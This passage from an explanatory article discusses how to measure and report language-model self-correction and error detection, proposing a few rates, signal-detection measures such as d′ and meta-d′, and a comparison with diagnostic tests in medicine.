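Papers also use the same name for different measures. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) uses "recovery rate" for the share of responses scoring 1 or below on a rubric that rise to at least 2 after the model is asked to reconsider. Other recovery rates measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

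Incomplete reporting is another problem that a convention could solve. In one test by Huang and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before self-correction and 183 afterwards. Reitich shows that, given these totals, the model could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, a recovery rate of 0% to 100%, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. Readers could have calculated the actual rate if the paper had reported how many answers stayed right, stayed wrong, changed from right to wrong, and changed from wrong to right.

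A committee could therefore settle the names, the counts, the prompts and the treatment of unreadable answers. It could do less about the differences between models' errors, because that takes a reliable way to classify them. It would be harder still to agree on how serious each error is and which reasoning steps are correct. A committee could give harmful changes a weight of 3, or declare one expert's reasoning correct, and everyone could then calculate the same score. But that score wouldn't suit users for whom errors have different consequences, and it couldn't be used to distinguish a bad argument from a good one that the expert hadn't considered.

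### The case for a few measures

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by two rates, sensitivity for sick people and specificity for healthy ones, rather than a single score. A clinic combines these with how common the disease is among its patients and how serious each kind of mistake would be. On this view, researchers should agree on a few numbers instead of looking for one. These would be initial accuracy, R and H for revision, and accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones for finding errors. A reader can use the three revision numbers to calculate every score in the table for models A and B and apply any weight to harm.

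There is already a theory for analysing pairs of rates like these. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to say "yes". Its basic measure is

d′ = z(share of flawed solutions flagged) − z(share of sound solutions flagged)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a strict verifier flags 90% of flawed solutions and 50% of sound ones, while a lenient verifier flags 50% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 1.28, so by this measure they are equally good at telling the two apart and differ only in strictness. A third verifier that flags 70% and 30% has a d′ of 1.05, which is lower, although the harmonic mean of its two accuracies is higher (70 compared with 64). A d′ therefore can't replace the two rates, because someone who pays for false alarms also needs to know how strict the verifier is.

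*Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses a related measure, meta-d′, to test how well models' confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident the models are overall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that meta-d′ strictly applies only to questions with two options, and uses a simpler variant for free-text answers.

R and H change with the prompt and the mix of problems, and critics can object to this. The sensitivity of many medical tests also depends on the patients, because the tests detect advanced disease more easily than early disease. Medical researchers therefore describe the test and the patients along with the result. Reitich recommends much the same for models, with researchers recording whether each answer was right before and after an operation, publishing the counts, and measuring the rates again when the task or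 the input changes.

The comparison with medicine is also weaker because a model that corrects itself produces the errors it has to find, whereas a diagnostic test doesn't cause the patient's disease. The model's sensitivity therefore isn't independent of those errors. Reitich also distinguishes verdicts from revisions. A verifier that only accepts or rejects an answer has false-positive and false-negative rates, just as a diagnostic test does. A model that revises can notice an error and replace it with another wrong answer, which a diagnostic test can't do, so the comparison fits error detection better than correction.

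A small set of measures is realistic for tasks with an answer key, where several groups have already arrived at the same two rates. Three numbers per model are harder to put on a leaderboard than one, but a hospital and a game developer can use them to reach different decisions from the same results. For open-ended clinical or legal reasoning, researchers would first need experts who agree on which answers were right before and after revision.
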